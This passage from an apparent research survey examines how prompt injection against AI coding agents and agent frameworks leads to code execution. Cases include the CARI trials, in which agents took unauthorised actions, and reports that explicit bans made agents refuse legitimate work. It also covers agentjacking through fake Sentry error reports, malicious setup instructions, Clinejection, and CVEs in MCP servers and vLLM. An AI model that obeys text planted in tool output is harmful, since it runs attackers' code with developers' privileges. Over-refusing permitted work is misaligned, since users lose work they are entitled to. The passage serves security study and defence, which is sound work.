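The `ctypes` gap turned up elsewhere that summer. Underhill (2026) reports in *DEF CON 34* that Vladimir Tokarev and Saar Pearl of the security company Cyera found it in seven products that use Pyodide, a version of Python that runs inside JavaScript environments. One was smolagents, an agent framework from Hugging Face. The products had restricted dangerous Python modules but left `ctypes` available, which let code reach the JavaScript program outside. Some maintainers redesigned their products, others archived the affected component, and a third group argued that whoever deploys the software is responsible for isolation. That position is defensible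 if it is plainly documented, but a developer who installs something described as a sandbox could reasonably expect it to isolate code.

### Tool servers and output parsers

When an agent calls a tool server, a model generates the arguments, and that model may have just read a stranger's file. The server's developer may wrongly assume that the function name and arguments came from a cooperative program.

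The MCP server mcp-markdownify-server converts presentations, web pages and other material into Markdown. Ma and colleagues use one of its flaws, CVE-2025-5273, as an example, but this flaw let attackers read files, not execute code. According to Snyk's *Files or Directories Accessible to External Parties Affecting mcp-markdownify-server package* (2025), a crafted prompt could make the server's `get-markdown-file` tool read arbitrary files on the host. When Snyk published this in May 2025, the maintainer had written a fix but not released it. OSV's *CVE-2025-5273* (2025) lists versions before 1.0.0 as vulnerable.

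A separate flaw in the same server, CVE-2025-58358, did allow code execution. The tool for converting PowerPoint files inserted the file's path into a shell command. Shells treat some characters as instructions, so a path containing them could run a second command. GCVE's *GHSA-45QJ-4XQ3-3C45* (2025), a copy of the GitHub advisory, includes a demonstration in which a user asks the agent to read a Markdown file. Text in the file steers the model into calling the PowerPoint tool with a malicious path, and the attack works even if no presentation exists.

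The same server therefore provided both the file reader that brought the attacker's text into the model's context and the tool that passed the resulting argument to a shell. A reviewer who looked only at the file reader might have considered it harmless, since its job is to return text.

The advisory recommends starting the converter without a shell. The server would pass the program's name and its arguments as separate items, as a parameterised query separates code from data, so a path containing shell commands would be treated as the name of a file that doesn't exist. Version 0.0.2 fixed the command injection but, judging by the two records, still had the file-reading flaw.

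CVE-2025-9141 is a flaw in the parser vLLM used for tool calls from Qwen3-Coder, a coding model from Alibaba. vLLM has several such parsers because different models write tool calls in different formats. This one had to work out the type of each argument. According to Miggo's *CVE-2025-9141*, if an argument wasn't of a standard type and the parser couldn't read it as JSON, the parser passed it to Python's `eval` as a last resort.

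That code ran on the model server before any tool call reached the application, so the application could not have stopped the attack even by carefully checking every call.

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026) lists three preconditions: the operator had to have turned on tool calling, the operator had to have selected the Qwen3-Coder parser, and the argument's type had to be missing or unrecognised. The exposure was also short, since Wiz's *CVE-2025-9141* dates the parser's arrival to July 2025 and the patch, version 0.10.1.1, to 20 August, the day the flaw became public. A parser like this doesn't need `eval`. It could leave an argument of unknown type as plain text, or use Python's standard function for reading literal values, which doesn't execute anything.

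Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9141* rates the flaw below critical because the attacker needs valid login credentials. An attacker who sends requests directly to the server does need them, and can then describe a tool with an untyped argument. In an indirect injection, the attacker places text somewhere such as a web page, and an honest application sends it to the server using its own credentials. This attacker doesn't write the tool descriptions, so the attack depends on the application's developer having left out a type.

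### Local control interfaces

AutoJack, the attack that reached AutoGen Studio through a browsing agent, exploited trust based on where a request came from. AutoGen Studio connects an agent to an MCP server on the same machine by running a command that starts the server. Its development version accepted this command over a WebSocket, a lasting two-way connection that a web page can open to a server. Microsoft found three weaknesses in this interface.

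The first was the interface's check on connections, which accepted only those whose "origin", as reported by the browser, was the local machine. Microsoft argues that this stops a hostile page in a person's browser but not one in an agent's browser, because anything the agent loads inherits the local machine's identity.

That explanation is odd because a browser normally reports the site a page came from, whichever machine the browser runs on, so an outside page should fail the check in an agent's browser too. Microsoft ran its demonstration on a single workstation, which might have hidden the difference. An agent that can run code could get past the check more simply, because a program that opens its own connection can report any origin.

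AutoGen Studio's MCP addresses also required no login. The authentication code skipped them because the code handling them was supposed to do its own check, but that code never did. A developer who had turned on GitHub login would have protected the ordinary web interface but left the MCP addresses open.

The last weakness was the sink, where the interface read the command and its arguments from the connection's address and ran them without checking that the program was an MCP server. In Microsoft's demonstration, a developer asked an agent to summarise a web page. The page opened the connection by itself, and the calculator started under the developer's account.

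The model only had to open the page, as the user had asked, and a script on the page carried out the attack. Training the model to ignore instructions in documents would not have helped, because the attack didn't depend on the model following any. Microsoft notes that its own injection detector, Prompt Shields, doesn't intercept the script either. An attacker could still use an injection earlier to steer the agent to the page.

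The affected code never shipped in a release on the Python Package Index (PyPI), where most people get Python software. Microsoft confirmed this by inspecting the current published version, 0.4.2.2. The only developers exposed were those who built AutoGen Studio from its main source branch after the MCP plugin was added and before the code was fixed.

In the fixed version, a caller first registers the command through a separate request, and the server stores it under a random identifier. The WebSocket accepts only stored identifiers, so a page can't put a command in the address. The MCP addresses also go through the normal login check, but that check does nothing if the developer has turned authentication off, which AutoGen Studio allows. The fix, as Microsoft describes it, also doesn't limit which programs a legitimate caller can start. For people building their own agents, Microsoft recommends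 an allowlist of programs that may run as MCP servers, and running the browsing agent under a different identity from the developer's, for example in a virtual machine.

### What the cases share and where they differ

| Software | Where the attacker's text enters | Sink | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langroid | A question to a public application | pandas `eval()` | Input filter, then a repair of the filter |
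| Semantic Kernel (.NET) | Any text that can steer the agent | File write on the host | Helper hidden from the model; path checks |
| MS-Agent | A document or code the agent analyses | Shell | None as of 2 March 2026 |
| CrewAI | A prompt or outside content | Python without a container | Tool removed |
| mcp-markdownify-server | A Markdown file | Shell | Command injection fixed in 0.0.2 |
| vLLM | A request to the model server | Python `eval()` in the parser | Patched in 0.10.1.1 |
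| AutoGen Studio | A web page | Process launcher | Login check; command stored on the server |

Programmers have known for decades not to evaluate untrusted strings, build shell commands from file names or leave a control interface without a login. Agents change who can reach these sinks. A download helper's path argument used to come from a programmer, and a connection from the same machine used to come from its owner. Once an agent can supply either one, an assumption that was reasonable when someone wrote the code stops being true, often without any change to the code.

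What the model has to do varies greatly between the attacks. In AutoJack, it only had to open a page. In the vLLM attack, it had to reproduce a particular string as an argument, and in the attack on Semantic Kernel, it had to make two tool calls in the right order, so a more resistant model would have made the last two attacks less reliable.

The repairs also differ in how long they are likely to last. Developers could permanently stop the model from choosing where files went on the host, and stop a shell from interpreting the name of a presentation, because no user wanted either ability. But Langroid's users want calculations that nobody planned for, and MS-Agent's users want a shell. Filters failed in both, and CrewAI stopped running code itself.

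Even a simple repair depends on knowing what the developer intended. Ma and colleagues tested 20 combinations of repair agent and model, and 16 fixed no flaws in at least one of three categories, one of which was tool actions. Each category has only four to seven flaws, so a score of zero is less serious than it sounds. But the result fits the Semantic Kernel case, where the main repair was to delete one label and the hard part was realising that the label shouldn't have been there.

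## Why are coding agents and automated pipelines harder to protect?

Microsoft could hide a download helper from the model because no user wanted the model to call it, but users want a coding agent to run commands. *Practical Agentic Software Supply Chain Security* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code are productive because they can install dependencies, run tests and apply patches without a person stepping in each time. They do this through the developer's own shell, so an attacker who steers the agent can use that shell too.

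*NomShub Vulnerability Chain Exposes Hidden Risks in AI Coding Tools* (Underhill, 2026) describes a flaw of this kind in an AI code editor. A developer only had to open a malicious repository to give the attacker lasting shell access. The security company Straiker concluded that when an agent can run shell commands, a successful prompt injection "becomes equivalent to remote code execution".

A coding agent's framework is designed to pass almost any command `c` to the shell `E`. The defender therefore can't make `g(y)` harmless for every output `y` and has to work out whose instructions a command follows, which is often unclear from the command alone.

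Knowing who wrote the instructions is of limited help, because a developer who asks an agent to set up an unfamiliar project wants it to follow instructions written by strangers. Hardy's compiler at least held two separate permissions, one from the user and one from the operators, whereas here the user has in effect told the agent to take directions from someone else's text.

### How outside text reaches a coding agent

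A coding agent reads text from many places in the course of a normal day:

| What the agent reads | Who can write it | Why the agent reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Project files and code comments | The project's authors and anyone whose changes they accept | To learn how to build and run the project |
| Package documentation | The package's vendor | To find out how to install and use the package |
| Issues and pull requests (proposed changes) | On a public project, anyone with an account | To fix a bug or review a change |
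| Error reports and logs | Anyone who can cause or submit an error | To find out what went wrong |
| Test results and service responses | Whoever runs the tests or the service | To see whether a change worked |
| Tool descriptions and skills | Whoever publishes them | To learn what the tools do |

(A skill is a package of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task.)

Researchers have attacked agents through most of these routes. In August 2025 Johann Rehberger published a report a day on prompt injection in AI tools. According to Willison, the tools covered by the middle of the month included ChatGPT, Codex, Cursor, Devin, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Google's Jules. One company's carelessness is unlikely to explain problems across so many vendors.

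Bad instructions can also spread without an attacker. Aikido, a security company, found skill files that told agents to run a package nobody had registered. A language model had probably invented the name, and people then copied the files between projects because the files looked like documentation and got less scrutiny than code. Aikido's researcher registered the name with a harmless placeholder and nobody was harmed, but anyone else could have registered it first.

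### When setup instructions are the attack

Developers routinely follow a project's setup instructions. In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) turned this routine into an attack. They work with 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for finding flaws in AI systems, and asked whether someone who controlled only a public repository could run code on the machine of a developer who opened it with Claude Code. They required that the repository contain no malicious code.

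In the demonstration, the developer asked Claude Code to get a newly copied project running. The agent read the setup notes, installed the requirements and tried to use the program, which stopped with an error message that included a command to initialise it. The agent ran the command, which fetched text from a source the attackers controlled and executed it, giving them an interactive shell under the developer's account. The developer saw two lines of routine setup messages.

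From that shell, an attacker could read access keys and passwords, and install a backdoor to keep access after the session ended. The harmful command was never in the repository, so the attacker could change it at any time without leaving a trace in the project's history.

A scanner looking for known malicious code would find nothing in the repository, but Hall and Engelbrecht's claim that no scanner would ever catch the attack seems too strong. The repository contained a script that downloaded text and executed it, which Monperrus notes developers have long recognised as dangerous. A careful reviewer might well stop at that script, even without knowing what it would download.

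A person who followed the same instructions by hand would also have lost control of the machine. The agent makes this more likely because it applies the suggested fix within seconds of the error, and the developer may not be watching. Hall and Engelbrecht want agents to show what a setup command will do, including any script it starts and anything that script fetches. This would help, though an attacker who controls the download can serve different content during the check than during the real run.

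The demonstration covers one agent and gives no success rate. The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* reports a separate test in which misleading documentation in a code library led Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to run attacker-supplied code while reviewing the library's security.

### Abandoned names in llms.txt files

Instructions written in good faith can become dangerous later. Some websites publish a file called llms.txt, which gives language models a short guide to the site so that they don't have to read every page, according to Common Crawl. On a software vendor's site, this file often includes installation commands.

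*AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a press report on a search for such files by researchers at the Israeli startup Pandex. They scanned 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms, and found 8,265 files. Of these, 120, each on a different site, pointed to a package or domain name that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a handful of these names and published packages that did nothing except contact their server when a machine ran them.

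The first contact from a Fortune 500 company came within an hour, and a few dozen more followed from startups and other Fortune 500 companies. The packages also recorded which programs had started the installation. These included Claude, Codex and Hermes, an agent from Nous Research.

Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* gives somewhat different figures of 8,565 files and 237 references to packages that were missing, misspelled, moved or out of date. One of the two file counts is presumably a typing error. The 237 may be individual references, whereas the 120 are files. Tom's Hardware reports that the first response came at four minutes and that the researchers found one name that somebody had already claimed and used for real malware.

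It is less clear whether the agents found these names in llms.txt. A record of which program started an installation doesn't show which document suggested it, and the same dead name could appear in a vendor's ordinary documentation. Common Crawl cites a two-month study of one site's logs in which four major AI crawlers never visited llms.txt. But crawlers that collect pages in bulk may behave differently from coding agents looking for installation instructions. The installations happened whichever document was responsible.

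Alon Hertz, one of the researchers, distinguishes this from prompt injection, in which someone deliberately plants malicious instructions. Here a real company put a harmless instruction in its own documentation, and it became dangerous only later, when the name it mentioned became available for anyone to register. Hertz is right by the definition used here, since the agent did what its user wanted. A detector for malicious text would find nothing, because the company wrote the instruction in good faith. The vendor can remove the name from its documentation or register it, and an agent could check who owns a package and how long it has existed before installing it.

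### Agentjacking: instructions inside an error report

Developers often use Sentry to collect error reports from their running applications. An application sends its reports with an identifier that lets its holder submit reports but not read them, so Sentry documents it as safe to publish. Many websites include the identifier in code that every visitor's browser downloads. When only people read the reports, the worst a stranger could do with the identifier was submit bogus ones.

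Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) showed in June how an attacker can run code on a developer's machine through a fake error report, an attack Tenet named "agentjacking". The attacker submits an error to Sentry with text that resembles Sentry's own advice on fixing problems. When a developer later asks a coding agent to deal with the unresolved errors, the agent fetches them through Sentry's MCP server, treats the attacker's text as guidance, and runs the code it recommends with the developer's full privileges.

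*New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Tenet confirmed the attack against more than 100 real-world targets, with an 85% success rate across the most popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. The agents ran the code even when instructed in their prompts to ignore untrusted data. Muncaster gives no breakdown by agent, so the 85% can't be used to compare them.

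The accounts differ on whether the figure of more than 100 refers to agents or companies. Tenet reports more than 100 agents in "controlled testing", with confirmed execution at organisations ranging from Fortune 500 companies to independent developers. SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* describes assistants at more than 100 companies, one of them a Fortune 100 technology firm. In both accounts, the attack worked outside a laboratory.

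Tenet also found 2,388 organisations with exposed identifiers that would accept a fake report. The attack works only if someone at the organisation has also connected a coding agent to Sentry and asked it to look at the errors, so fewer organisations are at real risk. Tenet sells security for AI agents, so it has a reason to prefer the larger number.

SC Media reports that Tenet notified Sentry on 3 June and that Sentry added a content filter. The filter doesn't stop agents from treating text from a tool as something to act on, which is the underlying cause. Sentry can't easily close the reporting channel either, because applications on strangers' computers must be able to report errors.

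### CARI: the same text in a different place

In October, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied a similar attack under controlled conditions in *CARI*, short for Cross-Boundary Adversarial Runtime Injection. "Runtime" means that the text comes back from software the agent is using at that moment.

In large projects, one team often runs a service while another builds a web page that uses it. The service is allowed to report its own errors, but it has no authority over the other team's files, passwords or shells. In CARI, the attacker controls the service and puts instructions in its error messages. The other team's coding agent reads the messages while debugging and carries out the instructions on its own machine, which makes the agent a confused deputy in Hardy's sense.

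This attacker is stronger than one who can only file an issue, because they already control part of the system under development. (Fu and colleagues call the attack "direct" because a live component sends the text. It still counts as indirect prompt injection here, since the agent meets the text while working.)

The main experiment used a small research agent, mini-swe-agent, with five models. The researchers built the same application in Python, Go, Java and Rust, tried ten attacks, and counted an attack as successful only if the agent completed the harmful action. The attacks succeeded in 2,845 of 3,000 trials, or 94.8%. The harmful actions included wasting computing resources, exposing information and making unauthorised changes to a project, so the figure does not measure how often an attacker could take full control of a machine.

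A smaller experiment may be more informative. Fu and colleagues kept the task, the harmful action and the malicious text the same, down to the byte, and changed only where the agent met the text:

| Where the text appeared | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A debugging document already in the project | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| A log relevant to the task | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| An error returned in response to the agent's own action | 93.3% | 97.8% |

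The percentages would be consistent with only 45 trials in each cell, but the differences are far too large to be chance. A tester who tried only the document with Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have concluded that the model almost always resisted this text. The results are also consistent with 0DIN's demonstration, where the agent ran the harmful setup step right after an error message that contained an instruction to run it.

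A likely explanation is that an agent needs information about why its last action failed, and that information normally appears in the error message. An agent that ignored error messages would be safe from this attack but nearly useless for debugging.

Commercial agents resisted the attacks better than the research agent, but the attacks still succeeded 61.3% of the time on Codex and 58.7% on Claude Code. Both products blocked several attacks that openly asked for sensitive operations, but attacks that resembled routine maintenance kept working, and rewording the failed attacks recovered much of their success rate. The products' resistance seems to have depended more on how a request was worded than on whether the service had a legitimate reason to make it.

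An attacker who runs a live service can also try again, which is harder for someone who plants a document. The service can repeat its instructions or adapt them to what the agent has done. In one attack, the service kept agents in debugging loops that used more than 2,000 times as many tokens as the benign task. In another, a compromised agent wrote the malicious text into a new file, and that text then influenced a new agent that had never contacted the service.

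General warnings in the prompt helped little. Explicit bans on certain operations stopped many more attacks, but they also made agents refuse legitimate work, as one would expect when that work requires the same commands as an attack.

### Coding agents also have ordinary bugs

Some weaknesses in coding agents can be fixed as easily as the one in the hotel search. In November, *AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) described a tool that looks for such weaknesses before release. The researchers ran it on five popular open-source projects (Aider, MetaGPT, Goose, Cline and Roo-Code) and found 44 vulnerabilities, including code injection, access to files outside the permitted directories and server-side request forgery. Twelve of the reported issues have received CVE numbers.

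AgentLens reads an agent's source code and settings and draws a graph of its components, with a link wherever one calls another or passes it data. It marks known or suspected weaknesses on the graph, along with the guardrails that might stop an attack. Then it looks for paths by which outside text could reach operations that could do damage. For each path, it writes a test input, places it in a realistic multi-turn conversation and runs the agent to see what happens.

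This last step matters because a dangerous function in the source code may be unreachable, or a permission check may stop the attack. AgentLens found an average of 14 candidate paths per agent, and about 63% of them led to a violation when it ran them. Lv and colleagues also compared AgentLens with other tools on Langflow, which is used to build agents. AgentLens confirmed 11 vulnerabilities, an earlier tool called AgentFuzz found three, and a third tool, which reads code without running it, had no confirmed findings.

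Running commands is normal behavior for a coding agent, so it isn't obvious what should count as a vulnerability. Lv and colleagues count only concrete security violations that occur with the agent's own guardrails in place. In Aider, for example, one model plans a change and a second carries it out. They found a setting in the code that turned off a check on the plan before it reached the second model. Maintainers can fix that without removing any functionality for users.

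The 44 findings come from auditors who had the source code and could prompt the agent directly. They show that the flaws are real, but an attacker who can only leave text in a repository might not be able to exploit all of them. Even if every flaw were fixed, the agent would still have a shell and would still follow setup instructions.

### Agents in build and release pipelines

Many projects use a pipeline, a series of automatic jobs that run on a server whenever something happens in the repository. For example, when somebody proposes a change, a job may build the software and run its tests. Other jobs publish releases and need credentials to do so. Developers now use coding agents in these jobs to sort issues and review changes.

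On a developer's laptop, an injection can work only once the developer asks for something that makes the agent read it. In a public project's pipeline, a stranger can often start the agent by opening an issue whenever they like, with nobody watching, and can open another if the first one fails.

*Clinejection* (Willison, 2026) summarises the security researcher Adnan Khan's account of an automated job run by the maintainers of Cline, a widely used coding agent. Whenever any user opened an issue in Cline's repository, the job started Claude Code to sort it. The prompt included the issue's title, and the job's settings let the agent run shell commands and read and write files. An attacker could therefore write a title that got Claude Code to run a command of their choice on the server.

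Khan's title describes the result as "Compromising Cline's Production Releases", which would fit the reported compromise of the Cline package in February 2026. Jobs in the same repository often share things such as stored credentials or cached files, so an attacker with a shell in a job that sorts issues may be able to reach a job that publishes releases, even though sorting issues doesn't require publishing credentials. A malicious release then goes to everyone who installs the package, including people who have never looked at the project's issues.

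Unlike a developer's own assistant, the agent that sorted Cline's issues didn't need a shell, its most dangerous tool, because it only had to read the issues and label them. The maintainers had given a general-purpose coding agent this narrow job without turning off its general-purpose tools.

Default settings can also give an agent powerful permissions. GMO Flatt Security examined the standard way of running Claude Code in GitHub pipelines. Unless the developer supplies another access token, the agent uses one that comes with Anthropic's GitHub app. This simplifies setup, but the token has powerful permissions, and an attacker could use them against the project through prompt injection if the job reads text from strangers.

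Plugins give attackers another way in. Red Hat (2026), in its guidance on plugins for Claude Code, warns that pipelines often run whatever code is on a plugin's main branch at that moment, and that this code can use the pipeline's repository write access, deployment keys or cloud passwords. One malicious change on that branch reaches everyone who installs the plugin afterwards. Red Hat also points out that a skill may call a command, which calls a script, which contacts an MCP server. The user agreed only to the installation, not to any of these steps.

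A coding agent in a pipeline has resisted at least one real attack. Pillar Security describes a campaign against popular GitHub repositories, run partly by an AI agent at a speed no person could match. One target used Claude Code to review proposed changes, and the attacker replaced the project's instructions for the reviewer with malicious ones. Claude Code detected the injection and refused it within 82 seconds. Pillar says no other control in the campaign stopped an attack at the moment of execution.

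That is good evidence that a model can resist a real attacker, and it fits Fu and colleagues' finding that Claude Code often blocks openly suspicious requests. But the campaign succeeded elsewhere. The attacker compromised the pipeline of Trivy, a security scanner made by Aqua Security, and stole credentials for a marketplace of editor extensions, then used the credentials to publish a malicious extension aimed at the coding assistants on developers' machines.

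### Plugin4Shell: no model to persuade

In September 2026 the security company AIR disclosed a flaw that let attackers run code through four coding agents without prompt injection. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* covers Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI, all of which can install plugins from online marketplaces.

A plugin that was safe when reviewed may change later. Marketplaces deal with this by "pinning" a plugin to the version they reviewed. Each version of the code has a hash, a long string calculated from its contents, and the marketplace gives the agent the hash of the reviewed version. If the contents change, so does the hash, and the agent should refuse to install the plugin.

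Constantin (2026) explains in *Plugin4Shell* that the agents asked for the pinned version but never checked what they received. Git, the program that fetches the code, lets people name branches (separate lines of development) and can confuse a branch name with a hash. An attacker who controlled the plugin's repository could use this to supply different code, and the agent would still report installing the reviewed version. Gemini CLI had a variant of the flaw with the same result.

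The victim only needed to have a plugin installed from a marketplace. The attacker needed control of the plugin's repository, which is a real obstacle, but AIR's earlier research covered 925 skills whose repositories someone had taken over, affecting 134,000 agents. That research also makes it hard to accept AIR's description of Plugin4Shell as the first supply-chain vulnerability in AI agents.

This attack worked because the software around the agent failed to verify a download, a mistake that programmers could have made in any plugin system. The model made no decision in the attack, so, as with AutoJack, neither better training nor a filter for malicious instructions would have stopped it.

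For the same reason, the fix is much simpler than any defense against a misleading README file. After fetching the code, the agent compares its actual hash with the pinned one and stops if they differ. Constantin says this check takes one line. A marketplace can't do it for the agent, because the agent fetches the code itself.

By 21 September, Anthropic had fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI had fixed it in Codex 0.146.0. Microsoft had not released a fix for GitHub Copilot. Google said it would not fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product, so anyone who keeps using it with plugins has to trust whoever controls each plugin's repository.

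## How common and how severe are these flaws?

Plugin4Shell and AutoJack did not require an attacker to manipulate a model's behavior, and neither do most recorded vulnerabilities in AI software. The total number of "AI vulnerabilities" is therefore a poor measure of how often prompt injection leads to code execution. Studies that look for this kind of flaw directly have found it in as few as under 2% and as many as 95% of the programs they examined. The rates differ largely because the studies examined different programs in different ways.

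### How many recorded flaws need a model?

Ma and colleagues started with 230 open-source components listed on Huntr, a platform that pays people to report flaws in AI software. They collected the vulnerabilities that three public databases recorded for these components, removed duplicates and had 2,888 left. Only 41 of these, or 1.4%, need a model somewhere in the attack:

| What the model produces | Flaws |
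|---|---|
| Code that the application executes | 20 |
| Database queries | 7 |
| Tool choices or tool arguments | 7 |
| Content that the application displays unsafely | 4 |
| Output that a parser handles unsafely | 3 |

Not all 41 let an attacker run code on the host. A malicious query may only damage a database, and unsafe display usually lets an attacker run a script in a reader's browser.

The total also depends heavily on the definition. An earlier version of the paper counted 205 flaws among the same 2,888, because a flaw qualified if the model was the entry point, an intermediate step or the target of the attack. The revised version counts a flaw only if the attack can't work without the model, which reduced the total by four-fifths.

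Huntr's list includes web servers, data-science libraries and file formats, so most of the flaws have nothing to do with prompts. *Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications* (Shen, Dai and colleagues, 2025) covers only agents. It examines 221 vulnerabilities in the 50 most popular agent applications on GitHub, gathered from the CVE catalogue, the projects' own advisories and users' issue reports. It classes 82 of the vulnerabilities, or 37%, as specific to agents.

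This category is broader than Ma and colleagues' because it includes flaws in how an application loads documents for retrieval. For example, one LangChain component collects web pages by following a site's own list of its pages. Whoever writes that list can add an address inside the company's network, and the component will fetch it before any model is involved. If we count only flaws where a model's output causes trouble in a tool, a parser or a browser, there are 62, or 28% of the 221. In 52 of these, the application used the model's output as a tool's arguments without proper checks, the most common single cause in the study. The largest group, though, was the 95 flaws in the user interface, where the mistakes were much the same as in any other web application.

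Keyword searches can inflate the numbers too. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, searched the US National Vulnerability Database for "MCP" in February 2026 and found 116 entries, of which only 35 were about open-source MCP servers. They added 18 flaws from issue reports, for a total of 53 flaws in 45 servers. In 43 of these flaws, untrusted input reached a sensitive operation. This is good evidence about what goes wrong in MCP servers, but it can't show what share of servers is vulnerable, because the sample includes only servers with a reported flaw.

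### What happens when researchers go looking?

Databases contain only what people have found and reported, so several teams have built tools to search for new flaws.

The first large search was the 2024 study by Liu and colleagues, who also wrote the formal definition of a vulnerable framework function. Their tool, LLMSmith, reads a framework's source code without running it and traces chains of calls from the functions offered to developers down to dangerous ones such as `exec`. It found 51 chains in 11 frameworks, which led the researchers to 20 vulnerabilities. Nineteen allowed remote code execution and one allowed an attacker to read and write files. An attacker could trigger 17 of them with a prompt, while the other three needed a crafted file or a direct request to the program. The work produced 13 CVE numbers. (Three of the 20 are LangChain functions that share one number, so another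 team might have reported a smaller total.)

Liu and colleagues then tried to attack 51 public applications and succeeded against 17, or a third. They achieved remote code execution in 16 and SQL injection in the other. Many of the failures had little to do with security, since 13 of the other 34 applications were malfunctioning and 10 couldn't run code. Only 20 of the 51 passed a test for whether they were really executing code, and 16 of those 20, or four-fifths, gave the attacker remote code execution.

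The attacks worked on 58.3% of the applications whose source code was available and 11.1% of the others. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to how much an attacker can learn from the code, but the way they selected applications probably contributed too. They found the open applications by searching GitHub for functions they already knew to be vulnerable. They found the closed ones by searching app directories by keyword, and many of these applications couldn't run code at all. The result is therefore weak evidence that keeping source code secret makes an application safer.

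A path through the source code can also be impossible to follow when the program runs. *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by fuzzing, which means feeding a program many automatically varied inputs and watching what it does. The paper's tool, AgentFuzz, finds dangerous operations in an agent's code and has a model write requests that should lead the agent to them. If a request doesn't reach the operation, AgentFuzz checks how far it got and rewrites it. It reports a flaw only when a harmless test value reaches the dangerous operation.

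The researchers ran AgentFuzz on 20 popular open-source agents with web interfaces and found 34 new flaws in 14 of them. They then confirmed by hand that all 34 were exploitable, although 14 required extra work to get past the model's instructions or safety training and five required an escape from a restricted code environment. They had received at least 23 CVE numbers. (One passage in the paper gives 27.)

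When Liu, Zhang and colleagues ran LLMSmith on the same 20 agents, it found 10 real flaws and raised 332 false alarms. The false alarms often occurred because an attacker couldn't control what reached the dangerous function, or because the developer had added a check that LLMSmith didn't detect. In the frameworks LLMSmith was built for, only 13.7% of the call chains it reported were false alarms.

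AgentFuzz's reported recall, the share of real flaws it finds, is 97%. This is weak evidence because the researchers measured it against 35 known flaws, 34 of which AgentFuzz had found itself. In a more useful check, they reviewed 83 of the roughly 790 operations that AgentFuzz had cleared and found one that was vulnerable. If that rate held across all of them, AgentFuzz missed about ten flaws, though one case is very little to extrapolate from.

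Running each program limits how many a team can test. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) returned to reading source code in *TaintP2X* to cover far more. Their tool treats a model's output as untrusted and traces it through the program to any of 236 dangerous functions. A language model then discards paths where users can't influence the prompt or where the program checks the output adequately.

He and colleagues scanned 4,772 GitHub repositories that used a model and contained a potentially dangerous function. They reported 101 suspect paths in 75 repositories (1.6%), and 74 of the paths ended in code or command execution. They submitted 40 issues to the developers, who had confirmed seven and fixed five when the paper came out. The true number of flaws is probably well above seven, since maintainers may not answer and the researchers did not submit some paths that advisories already covered.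 But it may be below 101, because only 78 of the 114 cases flagged in the paper's evaluation of the full system were genuine.

The tool also misses flaws. In a test on 35 known vulnerabilities, TaintP2X found 27, LLMSmith 17 and AgentFuzz seven. AgentFuzz scored low partly because it and LLMSmith, the two older tools, couldn't automatically build a working test environment for many of the programs. AgentFuzz did best in its own developers' comparison, worst in this one, and second to AgentLens in a test by AgentLens's developers. These comparisons are stronger evidence that every tool misses many flaws than that any one tool is best.

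Researchers have found more flaws as their searches have become more thorough. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) describes a program that tests sequences of tool calls, like the two calls needed to attack Semantic Kernel's file helper. The program found 365 flaws in 19 of 20 agent applications, and exploiting 302 of them required more than one tool.

| Tool | What the researchers tested | Programs with a finding |
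|---|---|---|
| LLMSmith | 51 public applications | 17 (33%), attacked successfully |
| AgentFuzz | 20 popular agents with web interfaces | 14 (70%), exploited by hand |
| TaintP2X | 4,772 repositories that use a model | 75 (1.6%), suspected |
| ChainFuzzer | 20 agent applications | 19 (95%) |

Someone who looks hard enough seems likely to find at least one such flaw in a popular open-source agent with powerful tools. The figures don't support an estimate for all agents in use, because most of the programs are open source, many are popular, and private agents inside companies are almost entirely missing. Researchers usually measure popularity in GitHub stars, which don't show how many machines run the software. Bug bounties also attract people to particular projects, so a framework may have many CVEs simply because more people examined it.

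In the LLMSmith and AgentFuzz studies, the attacker was a user who could type any prompt and try again. An attacker who can only leave text on a web page has less control over what the model receives. Some of these flaws would be much harder to exploit that way, but the studies don't measure how many.

### How severe are they?

Vulnerability databases grade severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10, with scores of 9 or more classed as critical. Ma and colleagues found that 51.2% of the 41 flaws that need a model were critical, although with so few flaws, chance alone could move that share by about 15 percentage points either way.

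They also found that this share was higher than in their two comparison groups, but the current version of the paper gives different gaps in the abstract (15.5% and 30.3%) and the body (28.8% and 35.1%). In both, the share is higher for flaws that need a model, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

Shen and colleagues studied 221 agent vulnerabilities. The average severity score was 7.89, and 74.1% were high or critical. Code injection was the most common of the 14 types, with 48 cases, and the most severe, with an average score of 9.24.

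These averages probably overstate the severity of a typical flaw, because people are more likely to report a serious bug than a trivial one, especially when a bounty depends on it. A CVSS base score also measures what an attacker could do once the conditions for the attack are met, not how many installations meet them. The hotel finder's flaw could therefore score close to 10 even though it was in a data store meant mainly for prototypes.

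Liu and colleagues achieved remote code execution in 16 applications. In 14 of them, they could open an interactive shell on the server and keep control of it. In four, they could gain administrator rights without a complicated exploit, and two of those four were already running with such rights. Many of the applications also kept their OpenAI keys in the server's environment variables, where any program the attacker ran could read them. An attacker who steals a key can run up charges on the owner's account. Liu, Zhang and colleagues point out that a container doesn't prevent the theft if the key is inside it.

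### How well do the repairs work?

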